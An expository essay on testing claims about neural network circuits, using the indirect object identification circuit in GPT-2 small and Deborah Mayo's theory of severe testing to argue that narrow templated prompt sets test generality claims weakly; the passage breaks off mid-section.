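# Test severity and narrow prompt sets in studies of neural network circuits

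## What a circuit study claims and how it tests the claim

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what procedure the network follows to produce an output. Much of this work on language models consists of circuit studies. A researcher picks a narrow task that a model can do, looks for a small set of internal components that carries it out, and describes what each component contributes. This description is a hypothesis about a mechanism. Researchers usually support it with experiments on a templated dataset, a set of prompts made by filling the slots of a few fixed sentences with different words.

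A hypothesis of this sort can pass its experiments and still be wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines the severity of a test as the probability that it would have exposed such an error. Judging severity requires knowing what the experiments consist of. In one of the most studied cases, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finds the name that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

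### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps using the idea of a residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, a running sum that starts as the token's list of numbers. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the stream, which does no computation itself.

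Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it computes a weight for each token so far (its attention pattern) and adds a transformed copy of the information at the tokens with large weights. The weights depend on how well a "query" from the current position matches a "key" from each of those tokens, and the "value" is the information the head copies. An MLP layer transforms the contents of each position separately.

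GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

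A model can be represented as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit as a subgraph that includes the input and output nodes and some of the edges between them. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement. A circuit can't run by itself because heads inside it still need input from components outside it, so whoever tests the circuit has to decide what to supply in place of that input.

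### Patching and ablation on one prompt

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object (IO), "Mary". John is the subject (S), and Wang and colleagues call the two occurrences of his name S1 and S2.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures what this does to the answer. It therefore needs a second prompt, the contrast prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build theirs by replacing S2 with the other name, which here gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". The experiment takes three runs of the model:

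1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the original prompt and stores the output of every head.
2. In the contrast run, the researcher feeds in the contrast prompt and records the model's answer.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the contrast prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored value from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

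If the patched run shifts the answer back towards "Mary", the head carries some information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses. The usual score is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. In a hypothetical case where the clean run gives +3.5, the contrast run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, patching the head restores 0.3 of the behaviour.

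The result of a patching experiment can depend on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into the contrast run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests which components suffice to restore the behaviour. Copying contrast activations into the clean run is called noising, and it tests which components the behaviour requires. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising just one has no effect because the other compensates, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both heads, noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one does not restore it.

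Ablation removes a component's contribution without targeting a particular difference between two prompts. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is crude because later components may rely on the output's average level, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, so it removes only the information that varies across the set.

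Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result concerns only the difference between the clean and contrast prompts. For example, if both prompts contain a repeated name, patching between them will miss a component that only detects that some name is repeated. The averages a study reports also describe the model's behaviour only on the study's prompt distribution (the population from which it draws prompts).

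### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates. One is "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A", where the model has to predict the final name. They filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name and word is one token long so that positions line up across prompts. They also used each template with the first two names in the opposite order. The templates are very similar. In all 15, the two people appear side by side, joined by "and", before one is named again. In 13, someone gives something or means to, and in the other two, someone says something after a long argument.

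The model does well on these prompts. Over 100,000 of them, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to other words.

For contrast prompts, the team kept the templates but used three unrelated names. For example, Alice and Bob might go to the store and Charlie might give the drink. No name repeats, so there is no longer a single plausible recipient. The team also used these prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation, separately for each template to hold grammar constant.

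The proposed mechanism is easy to state. Find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute these steps to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
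| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as the name movers do but push the name's score down |
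| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a finer version of activation patching that changes what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver while holding all the other heads at their original outputs. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits and found the name movers and their negative counterparts. Then they looked for heads that shape the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way down to layer 0. The finer tool seems to have been necessary, because Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they later patched whole heads one at a time on 500 IOI prompts, scoring by logit difference, although every head they detected belonged to the published circuit.

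The evidence for the roles is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. They put an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit (a correlation above 0.81). The team also calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

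The S-inhibition head experiments are the most informative in the study because they could have come out in more than one way. These heads might steer the name movers away from a certain name ("avoid John") or away from a certain place in the sentence ("avoid the first name"). Wang and colleagues built sentences in which these two signals conflict and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. Reversing the name signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal alone lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Both signals therefore exist, and position has the larger effect, which one would hardly guess from the description "drop the repeated name".

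The evidence for the early heads is weaker. The team checked attention patterns on random sequences of tokens, where 0.1 and 3.0 attended to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on that test, and the team kept its label but qualified it as "fuzzy", as they did for induction heads 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues list further checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time. They also did not investigate how induction heads, which other researchers knew for continuing repeated sequences, come to point to a position in this circuit.

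When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that other heads compensated, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. They labelled eight heads as backups because each had an effect size above 2% and no other label, though they call this cut-off arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the circuit. $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

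Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the model's performance. The gap between $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the score. However, the team left all the MLP layers running, so the circuit was not strictly alone. Knocking out every MLP after the first lowers the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads rely a good deal on MLPs whose role the circuit doesn't explain. The percentage also depends on the ablation method, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field.

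A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical procedures in parallel and either is enough, a researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this. For any set $K$ of heads from the circuit, one removes $K$ from the circuit and from the full model and compares the damage:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

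If the circuit contains everything relevant, it and the full model should perform similarly after the same set of heads, $K$, is removed from both. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the team sampled. The difference in performance was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. The team then ran a greedy search, which builds up $K$ head by head to make this difference large, and found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. One such set was heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The sets mix heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing. They write that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Shi and colleagues later ran formal statistical tests on the circuit, and it fell short of the ideal there too.

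Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit earns its place. For each head, it is enough to exhibit some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing the head as well changes the score. All 26 passed, with changes of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, and the researcher may choose $K$ freely. Head 11.9 cleared it by moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that had already lost its name movers and negative heads. The criterion also ignores the sign of the change. With the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 *raised* the score from 1.91 to 2.11, the opposite of what one expects from a head that copies the right answer, and this counted as a pass. (Backup heads may well be the explanation, but the test doesn't ask for one.)

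The most instructive result may be the comparison with a naive circuit that had half as many heads (13) and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Someone choosing on faithfulness alone would have picked the naive circuit, which the team considers less complete. Random sets and whole-class knockouts showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

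### Prompts designed to fool the model

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, then repeating the *other* name too should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to", so that both names occur twice before the blank.

The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. To check whether the extra sentence itself was the cause, the team ran a control in which that sentence repeated the name John instead. In the control, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and errors fell to 0.4%.

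This is a real but partial success. The prediction was specific, and the control could have undermined it. But taken literally, the three-step procedure has no name left to output once both are repeated, and the model still preferred Mary in more than three quarters of cases, so something else must be contributing. The authors point out that the S-inhibition heads now also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from all the prompts used to build the account, and that someone might have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

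### Four claims in one study

The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* offers an explanation of "how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task". A reader can take this to mean any of four claims, named below, which the experiments support to very different degrees.

- Relevance: these heads matter to the model's answer on these prompts.
- Sufficiency: these heads are enough to produce the model's answer on these prompts.
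- Role: each of these heads does the job that its label describes.
- Generality: this is how the model identifies indirect objects, on whatever prompts the task arises.

These claims run roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. The 13-head circuit scored nearly as well as the whole model, so a set of heads can be sufficient even if it omits heads that matter. A sufficient set can also include heads that contribute nothing, so Wang and colleagues needed a separate test for minimality.

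Relevance is the best supported of the four claims. Path patching shows large effects for the main heads, and only the small contributors are in doubt. The circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference when the MLPs are left intact, which supports sufficiency, but the greedy search is evidence against the stronger claim that the circuit contains everything the model uses. The role claim is 26 separate claims, one for each head. Several independent lines of evidence support the claims about the name movers, while the claim about head 0.10 rests on a fuzzy attention pattern.

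The claim that the circuit generalizes has the least evidence. Almost every experiment on the task used the 15 templates, all of which repeat the giver's name. In "Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", the indirect object is still Mary, but no name repeats, so the procedure of dropping the repeated name can't be applied. The account of the circuit could be entirely right about the templates and still tell us little about this sentence. Some of the evidence does reach beyond the templates. The checks on random tokens test what single heads do elsewhere, and the prompts with a second "Mary" differ from those the account was built on, but for those prompts the paper reports that the mechanism is not fully understood. The paper also describes its examples as narrow and compares them to model organisms in biology.

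### Circuit work in 2026

Templated datasets are still common. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies IOI on GPT-2 small again, partly because names, places and sentence forms vary in a controlled way and the answer is a single token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) patches between generated pairs of prompts that ask a model to count letters in a word. IOI has also become a standard benchmark task. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 IOI prompts to compare methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and kept back a private test set with unseen names and objects. The circuit is familiar enough that GPT-5 could describe its main parts in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credited the work to the wrong organisation. Sharkey and colleagues complain of "streetlight interpretability",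 the habit of studying tasks because they are easy to study.

Other researchers have started to ask whether a task has only one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. They also report that Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt, without patching, and found that the circuits fall into families.

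## What makes a test severe

Most of the experiments on the IOI circuit gave results that fit the account Wang and colleagues proposed. How strongly these results support the account depends on what the same experiments would probably have shown if it were wrong. Deborah Mayo bases a general theory of evidence on this question. She presented it in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), worked out a numerical version with the economist Aris Spanos, and used it in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) to take sides in long-running disputes about statistical method.

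### Two conditions

According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a hypothesis H passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with H less well.

Their informal example is a student who gets a very high mark in a difficult exam. The mark agrees with the claim that she has mastered the material. It is good evidence for that claim only if the second condition also holds, meaning that hardly any students who haven't mastered the material could get such a mark. If the questions had leaked a week earlier, the same mark would be weak evidence, because students who had memorised the answers would also get it.

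The example also separates two reasons for trusting an exam. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the standard theory of hypothesis tests with Egon Pearson, treated a test as a rule for action, justified because following it seldom leads to error in the long run. An examiner who passes everyone with a mark this high will rarely pass the wrong person. Mayo and Spanos use the same error rates to judge how hard it would have been for this particular student to get the mark without mastery. Readers of a circuit study also want to know about a particular case, such as what head 9.6 does, and a good track record for circuit papers in general would be only indirect evidence of that.

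Mayo's 2018 book distinguishes a weak and a strong requirement for severity. Under the weak requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of finding the claim's flaws, which Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test". The strong requirement adds that a claim gains support when it survives a test that was very capable of finding flaws. In *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), a part of the book that she posted online, Mayo calls the weak requirement the easiest to justify and says readers who accept only that can still go "pretty far along" with her. Most complaints about narrow prompt sets rely only on the weak requirement.

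The demand for severe tests comes from Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they come from serious attempts to refute it. Mayo keeps this demand and his view that science advances by finding and correcting errors, but she disagrees with him about what a theory gains by surviving such tests. Popper accepted only deductive inference, so for him a theory that has survived severe tests may be true, but its past record doesn't justify relying on it. Mayo and Spanos want a good test to provide that justification. They count a test as good only if someone can show that it has low error probabilities, and they accept that showing this takes inductive reasoning. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), Brian Haig, a psychologist who supports Mayo, adds that Popper gave few practical details about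 how to construct a strong test and that Mayo supplies them from ordinary statistics.

This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit, because on Popper's view even an excellent test record would give us no grounds for using the IOI account to predict how GPT-2 small will complete the next prompt.

### A worked example

Mayo introduces the calculation with an example about a water plant, which she repeats in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025). Engineers have repaired the plant's cooling system after an accident, and the water it discharges should now average no more than about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings at random times. The readings have a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, so their average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ degree. Suppose the average is 152 degrees.

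How severely has the claim "the true mean exceeds 151" passed? The claim is false if the true mean is 151 or less. Suppose it is exactly 151, which is the false case that is hardest to tell from a true one. Averages of 100 readings would then scatter around 151 with a standard error of 1, and 84% of them would fall below 152. So if the claim were false in this way, the inspectors would have had an 84% chance of a less favourable result than the one they got. Any lower true mean would make the chance higher still, so the severity is at least 0.84, and by convention this lowest value is the one to report. In general, for an observed average $\bar{x}$ and $n$ readings with standard deviation $\sigma$,

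$$\text{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = P(\bar{X} \le \bar{x};\ \mu = \mu_1) = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{x} - \mu_1}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean, $\mu_1$ is the value the claim says it exceeds, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, use the same formula for the case with an average of 152. The table adds a lower average and a larger sample.

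| Claim | 100 readings, average 152 | 100 readings, average 151 | 400 readings, average 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exceeds 150 | 0.98 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| Mean exceeds 151 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Mean exceeds 152 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Mean exceeds 153 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

One set of readings can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for a slightly bolder one. The severity with which a claim is tested also changes with the average and the number of readings. Mayo and Spanos therefore write severity as a function of the test, the result and the claim. A description of an experiment as severe is incomplete without the claim it tested, and this applies to the four claims in the IOI study as much as to the water plant.

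The 0.50 for "the mean exceeds 152" means that if the mean were exactly 152, an average this high would turn up half the time. None of the numbers in the table is the probability that a claim is true. The numbers also don't depend on which hypothesis the inspectors choose as their null hypothesis (the default that a test sets out to reject). Mayo is unhappy with the null hypothesis used in the story. In *Call for reader replacements! First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2024), she remarks that the more serious mistake at a water plant would be to miss a rise in temperature, so the natural null hypothesis would be that the mean is 150 or more. Changing the null this way would change what the inspectors report by default, but the severity of "the mean exceeds 151" would still be 0.84.

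### Severity and power

The power of a statistical test against an alternative is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis if that alternative is true. Researchers compute power before they collect data, using a fixed cut-off. Severity depends on the actual result and applies to a specific claim, and one can be high when the other is low.

Suppose the water inspectors decide in advance to reject "the mean is at most 150" if the average reaches 152. If the true mean were 153, they would reject with probability 0.84, so the test has high power against 153. This high power makes a rejection alone poor evidence for a large effect, such as a mean above 153. A mean of exactly 153 would make the claim "the mean exceeds 153" false and would still produce an average of 152 or more 84% of the time. If the average is exactly 152, the severity of that claim is therefore only 0.16.

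Power is more useful when a test fails to reject. In remarks addressed to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Neyman complained that some scientific writers treat a hypothesis as confirmed whenever a reliable test fails to reject it, which he called "a little rash". If the test had little chance of detecting a departure from the hypothesis, the failure to reject shows nothing. Mayo and Spanos agree, but they find power too coarse because it is the same whatever average is observed. In their main example, the null hypothesis is that a mean is at most 12, the standard error is 0.2 and the test rejects above about 12.4. Its power against 12.2 is only 0.17, so judged by power alone, no failure to reject would be good evidence that the mean is at most 12.2. The severity of that claim, however, depends on the observed average: it is 0.17 if the average is 12.39, 0.69 if it is 12.1, and 0.98 if it is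 11.8. They also imagine a Ms Rosy, who observes an average of 12.3, fails to reject, and concludes that the mean is no higher than 12.1. Her claim has a severity of 0.16. With the same data, the claim that the mean is no higher than 13 would have a severity above 0.999.

The IOI study provides a real example of this problem. If Wang and colleagues had tested completeness only with random sets of heads, they could have reported that the circuit passed. The greedy search showed that random sets were a poor way to find missing parts, so the circuit's good results on them were weak evidence that it was complete.

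Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, points out that the severity of a claim does not converge as the sample grows if the true value lies exactly at the claim's boundary. If the true mean is exactly 151, the severity of "the mean exceeds 151" is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whether there are 100 readings or a million. A researcher who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.95 will therefore accept this false one in 5% of samples, however large they are. Glymour concludes that the threshold has to rise with the sample size. The result has limited force because it concerns a claim that is false by the smallest possible margin. If the true mean were 150, more readings would push the severity of "the mean exceeds 151" towards zero.

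Cella and Martin accept Mayo's figures when a test rejects the null hypothesis but dispute them when it doesn't. For example, an average of 151 is too low to reject "the mean is at most 150", so an inspector might ask whether the data support "the mean is at most 152". Mayo's severity for this claim is 0.84. Cella and Martin object that the inspector chose the claim after seeing the data and made no allowance for that freedom. They define a measure of support that limits the chance of strongly supporting even one false claim, whatever claims the inspector picks. When built from the same test, their measure gives the claim no support. A version built from the likelihood of the data gives it 0.68. Circuit researchers have the same freedom to choose claims, since they usually decide which heads to describe, and how, after seeing the patching results.

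### A head that copies a name

The two conditions and the formula are Mayo and Spanos's. The following example applies them to an invented attention head.

Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head copies the name that appears only once in the prompt. A rival hypothesis, which the test should distinguish from this claim, is that the head always copies the first name in the prompt. The researcher runs the head on many prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In every prompt, the name that appears once also comes first. The head copies that name every time, which agrees with the claim.

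A head that always copied the first name would have produced exactly the same results. If the rival were true, the probability of a less favourable result would be 0, so the severity of the test against this rival is 0. A thousand more prompts of the same form would leave it at 0. This is the weak requirement at work, and to apply it one needs only to notice that the two hypotheses make the same predictions. (Wang and colleagues avoided this particular trap by using each template with the names in both orders.)

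To separate the two hypotheses, the researcher writes ten new prompts and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the name that occurs once comes first or second. A head that copies the first name is now right on each prompt with probability 1/2. There are ten ways for it to get nine right and one way to get all ten, so

$$P(\text{nine or more right}) = \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

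If the real head gets nine right, the severity against the first-name rival is the probability that this rival would have scored eight or fewer, which is 1013/1024, or about 0.99. If the head gets only seven right, the severity is 0.83.

If the researcher had instead put the unrepeated name second in all ten prompts, a head that always copied the first name would have failed every time, but a head that always copied the *second* name would have got all ten right. Choosing the order by coin flip guards against both.

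The figure of 11/1024 depends on the ten results being independent. Suppose the researcher fills two templates with five sets of names each and tosses the coin once per template. A first-name head will get each group of five entirely right or entirely wrong, so it gets all ten right with probability 1/4. The ten prompts provide no more evidence against a first-name head than two would. Prompts from the same template share every feature that the researcher didn't vary, so the number of prompts in a templated dataset can be much larger than the number of separate chances a false claim had to fail.

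The severity of 0.99 for nine right out of ten also holds only against a rival that is right half the time. A rival that is right on four prompts in five would score nine or more with probability 0.38, so the severity against it is 0.62. A third rival is a head that copies the name that differs from the last name mentioned. This rule gives the right name on every one of these prompts, whichever way the coin lands, because the repeated name is always the last one before the blank. If the head followed the rule without mistakes, it would always score ten, and the severity against it would be 0.

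The analogy with the water plant weakens here. The ways in which "the mean exceeds 151" can be false lie along a scale, and a mean of exactly 151 is the hardest to rule out, so a single number covers them all. There is no such scale for accounts of what a head does. Mayo and Spanos do say one should ask how often the data would agree with a hypothesis "under specific denials" of it, and for a circuit each of these denials has to be named. The ten-prompt test can meaningfully be called "severe against the first-name rival", but calling it just "severe" would overstate what it tests.

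### Priors and base rates

Bayesian statisticians give each hypothesis a prior probability and use the data to update it. Severity does not use priors, so a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Suppose someone runs the ten-prompt test on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Three heads copy the name that occurs once, and they always pass. The other 141 are right half the time, independently of each other. On average, about 1.5 of them will score nine or more and pass. Roughly a third of the heads that pass will therefore have the wrong label, even though the test had a severity of about 0.99 for each head taken separately.

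Part of Mayo's reply is that she has a different goal. In a lecture summary, *Severe Testing* (2019), she distinguishes the goal of having well-tested claims from that of having highly probable ones, and she traces many disagreements over statistical reform to this difference. A second reply is that the example misdescribes the test, because the researcher searched 144 heads and the search is part of the procedure. Mayo and Spanos hold that error probabilities should be adjusted for multiple testing if it changes how well the procedure can reveal the error of interest, and here it plainly does. If no head in the model copied the name that occurs once, and all 144 were right half the time, the probability that at least one would score nine or more would still be 0.79. So the claim "this model has a copying head" has a severity of about 0.21 if it rests on one success in such a search.

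The second reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone deciding whether to trust the label on a given head wants to know how likely the label is to be right, which depends on the base rate as well as the test's error rate. If the base rate is known, ignoring it is a mistake. For claims about what heads do, estimates of the base rate are currently mostly guesswork. This is a practical reason to report severity, but it doesn't make severity a substitute for the base rate.

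Christian Robert (2011) makes a different Bayesian objection in *Error and Inference*, a review of a book that Mayo and Spanos edited. He doesn't see why Mayo's two conditions should favour significance tests over the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The Bayes factor needs no prior probability for either hypothesis. If a true copying head is right 95% of the time, getting exactly nine out of ten right is about 32 times as probable for it as for the first-name rival. On the original prompts, where the name that occurs once always comes first, a perfect copying head and a first-name head would both always succeed, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the prompts provide no evidence either way. A Bayesian and a follower of Mayo will therefore make the same complaint about a prompt set that can't separate two hypotheses.

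Bayesians and error statisticians still disagree about whether results that didn't occur should count. The figure of 11/1024 includes the chance of ten right, although the head got nine. A Bayesian considers only the probability of the result that occurred. Mayo and Spanos count the other possible results too, because error rates describe how a procedure would behave, and they need those rates to say how easily a false claim would have passed. But the two camps overlap. Haig notes that the statistician Andrew Gelman uses Bayesian methods to build models and then tries hard to falsify them. According to Haig, Gelman regards this philosophy as essentially error-statistical, Mayo's term for her own approach.

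### Rivals that nobody has listed

The second condition concerns what would probably have happened if the hypothesis were false. But a hypothesis can be false in countless ways, including ways nobody has thought of. Mayo uses this point against Bayesians. To calculate the probability of a hypothesis, they need the probability of the data if it is false, and this "catchall" alternative includes every unknown rival. Robert replies that Mayo has the same problem, since she too needs a probability for the data when the hypothesis is false. He adds that no method works against an unlimited set of rivals, because for every dataset there is some model that fits it perfectly. This means that the lowest severity is always 0 if every conceivable rival counts.

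Mayo's solution is to test smaller claims. In Haig's summary of her 1996 book, researchers break a large question into local hypotheses that they can investigate with reliable methods, and they connect these to the data through models of the experiment. Within a local question, the ways of being wrong may be few enough to cover. For example, "the mean exceeds 151" is false only if the mean is 151 or less. Mayo and Spanos also warn against inferring an explanation from a statistical result. A severe test can establish that the average concentration of lead in some people's blood is above 12 units, but not where the lead came from.

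The warning applies to circuit studies. An experiment may show beyond doubt that patching a head changes the logit difference, and a reader may take this as support for the label on the head. The change in the logit difference corresponds to the lead in the blood, and the label is one explanation of it that a different experiment has to test. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the S-inhibition heads by setting the name signal against the position signal, which narrowed a broad question about the heads' role to one with two listed answers.

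Dividing claims into smaller ones has a drawback, because people often want the large claim. In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts (2013) asks whether an account on which all evidence comes from severe tests, and severity requires low error probabilities, can explain how scientists test high-level theories at all. The claim that the IOI circuit holds beyond its templates is also high-level by the standards of a single patching experiment. Roberts's objection seems right here, because nobody can list all the ways the claim might fail, so no honest calculation will give it a severity. A researcher can still say which rival claims the evidence excludes and how severely the claim was tested against each, and readers can then propose other rivals.

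Robert also objects that no test can nearly always accept a hypothesis when it is true and nearly always reject it when it is very slightly false. Mayo and Spanos's method partly addresses this, because it estimates how large a discrepancy the data can rule out, as with Ms Rosy's 12.1 and 13. Circuit researchers could likewise include a margin when they claim a role for a head, such as "This head copies the name that occurs once on at least 80% of prompts of this kind." Ten prompts can't support that claim well, because a head that was right exactly 80% of the time would score nine or more in 38% of such tests.

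### Circuit studies rarely have a statistical model

The water plant calculation needs readings taken at random, a known standard deviation and a normal distribution. Circuit studies seldom meet comparable conditions. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty across machine learning. Researchers compare methods on some datasets and want to generalise to others, but they have not defined the population the datasets come from. Classical theories of statistical testing assume random samples from a population of interest. Herrmann and colleagues argue that without such a population, a significance test adds little to a badly specified experiment, and that no statistical test can repair a poor design.

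If a research team writes 15 templates by hand and fills them with randomly sampled names, it can calculate how much an average would vary with different names. Even when correct, that calculation leaves out the larger uncertainty about different sentences, because the templates are not a random sample. With 100,000 prompts, the margin of error from the choice of names is tiny and may give readers more confidence than the 15 templates justify.

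Researchers can sometimes create the probabilities they need by randomising. In the ten-prompt test, the researcher used a coin to set the order of the names, so the test needed no assumption about how often English sentences put one name before another. Randomising works for any feature the researcher can vary at will, although the conclusion still applies only to the kinds of sentence in the test. Researchers can also put claims known to be wrong through the same test and count how many pass.

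Severity can also be judged without a number. In Mayo and Spanos's exam example, a reader can see why a leak would matter without knowing the distribution of marks. Mayo presents the strong requirement as an "argument from coincidence", in which several checks with different weaknesses agree and it would be a strange coincidence if they all misled in the same direction. The case for the name mover heads in the IOI circuit has roughly this form. Their attention patterns, the correlation between attention and logits, and the calculation of what each head writes when it attends to a name all suggest copying. The first two come from the same templates and could share a flaw, but the third is calculated from the head's own weights. A reader can see without assigning a probability that this agreement is better evidence than the single fuzzy attention pattern behind the label on head 0.10.

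Repetition helps for a similar reason. Mayo's *Notes on Excursion 1* (2024) quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who did not think an isolated significant result was enough to establish a phenomenon. He wanted scientists to know how to conduct an experiment that would "rarely fail" to produce a significant result. For a claim about a head, this would mean that other researchers can write their own sentences, with constructions the original team never used, and regularly get the predicted result.

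## How a narrow set of prompts lets a false claim pass

The size of a templated dataset is a poor guide to how severely it tests a claim. All the prompts share features that a rival mechanism could rely on, researchers often discard the prompts the model gets wrong, and a thousand prompts may amount to only a few dozen independent observations.

### Features that every prompt shares

A model may need a feature that is the same in every prompt, even though that feature can't explain why the model answers "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on the next. In all 15 IOI templates, the two people first appear side by side, joined by "and". In the published account of the circuit, the model starts by finding all the names in the prompt. In a rival account, it finds the pair and then picks one of its two members. Changing the names, places and objects doesn't change the pair structure, so both accounts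 predict the same answers no matter how many prompts the researcher generates.

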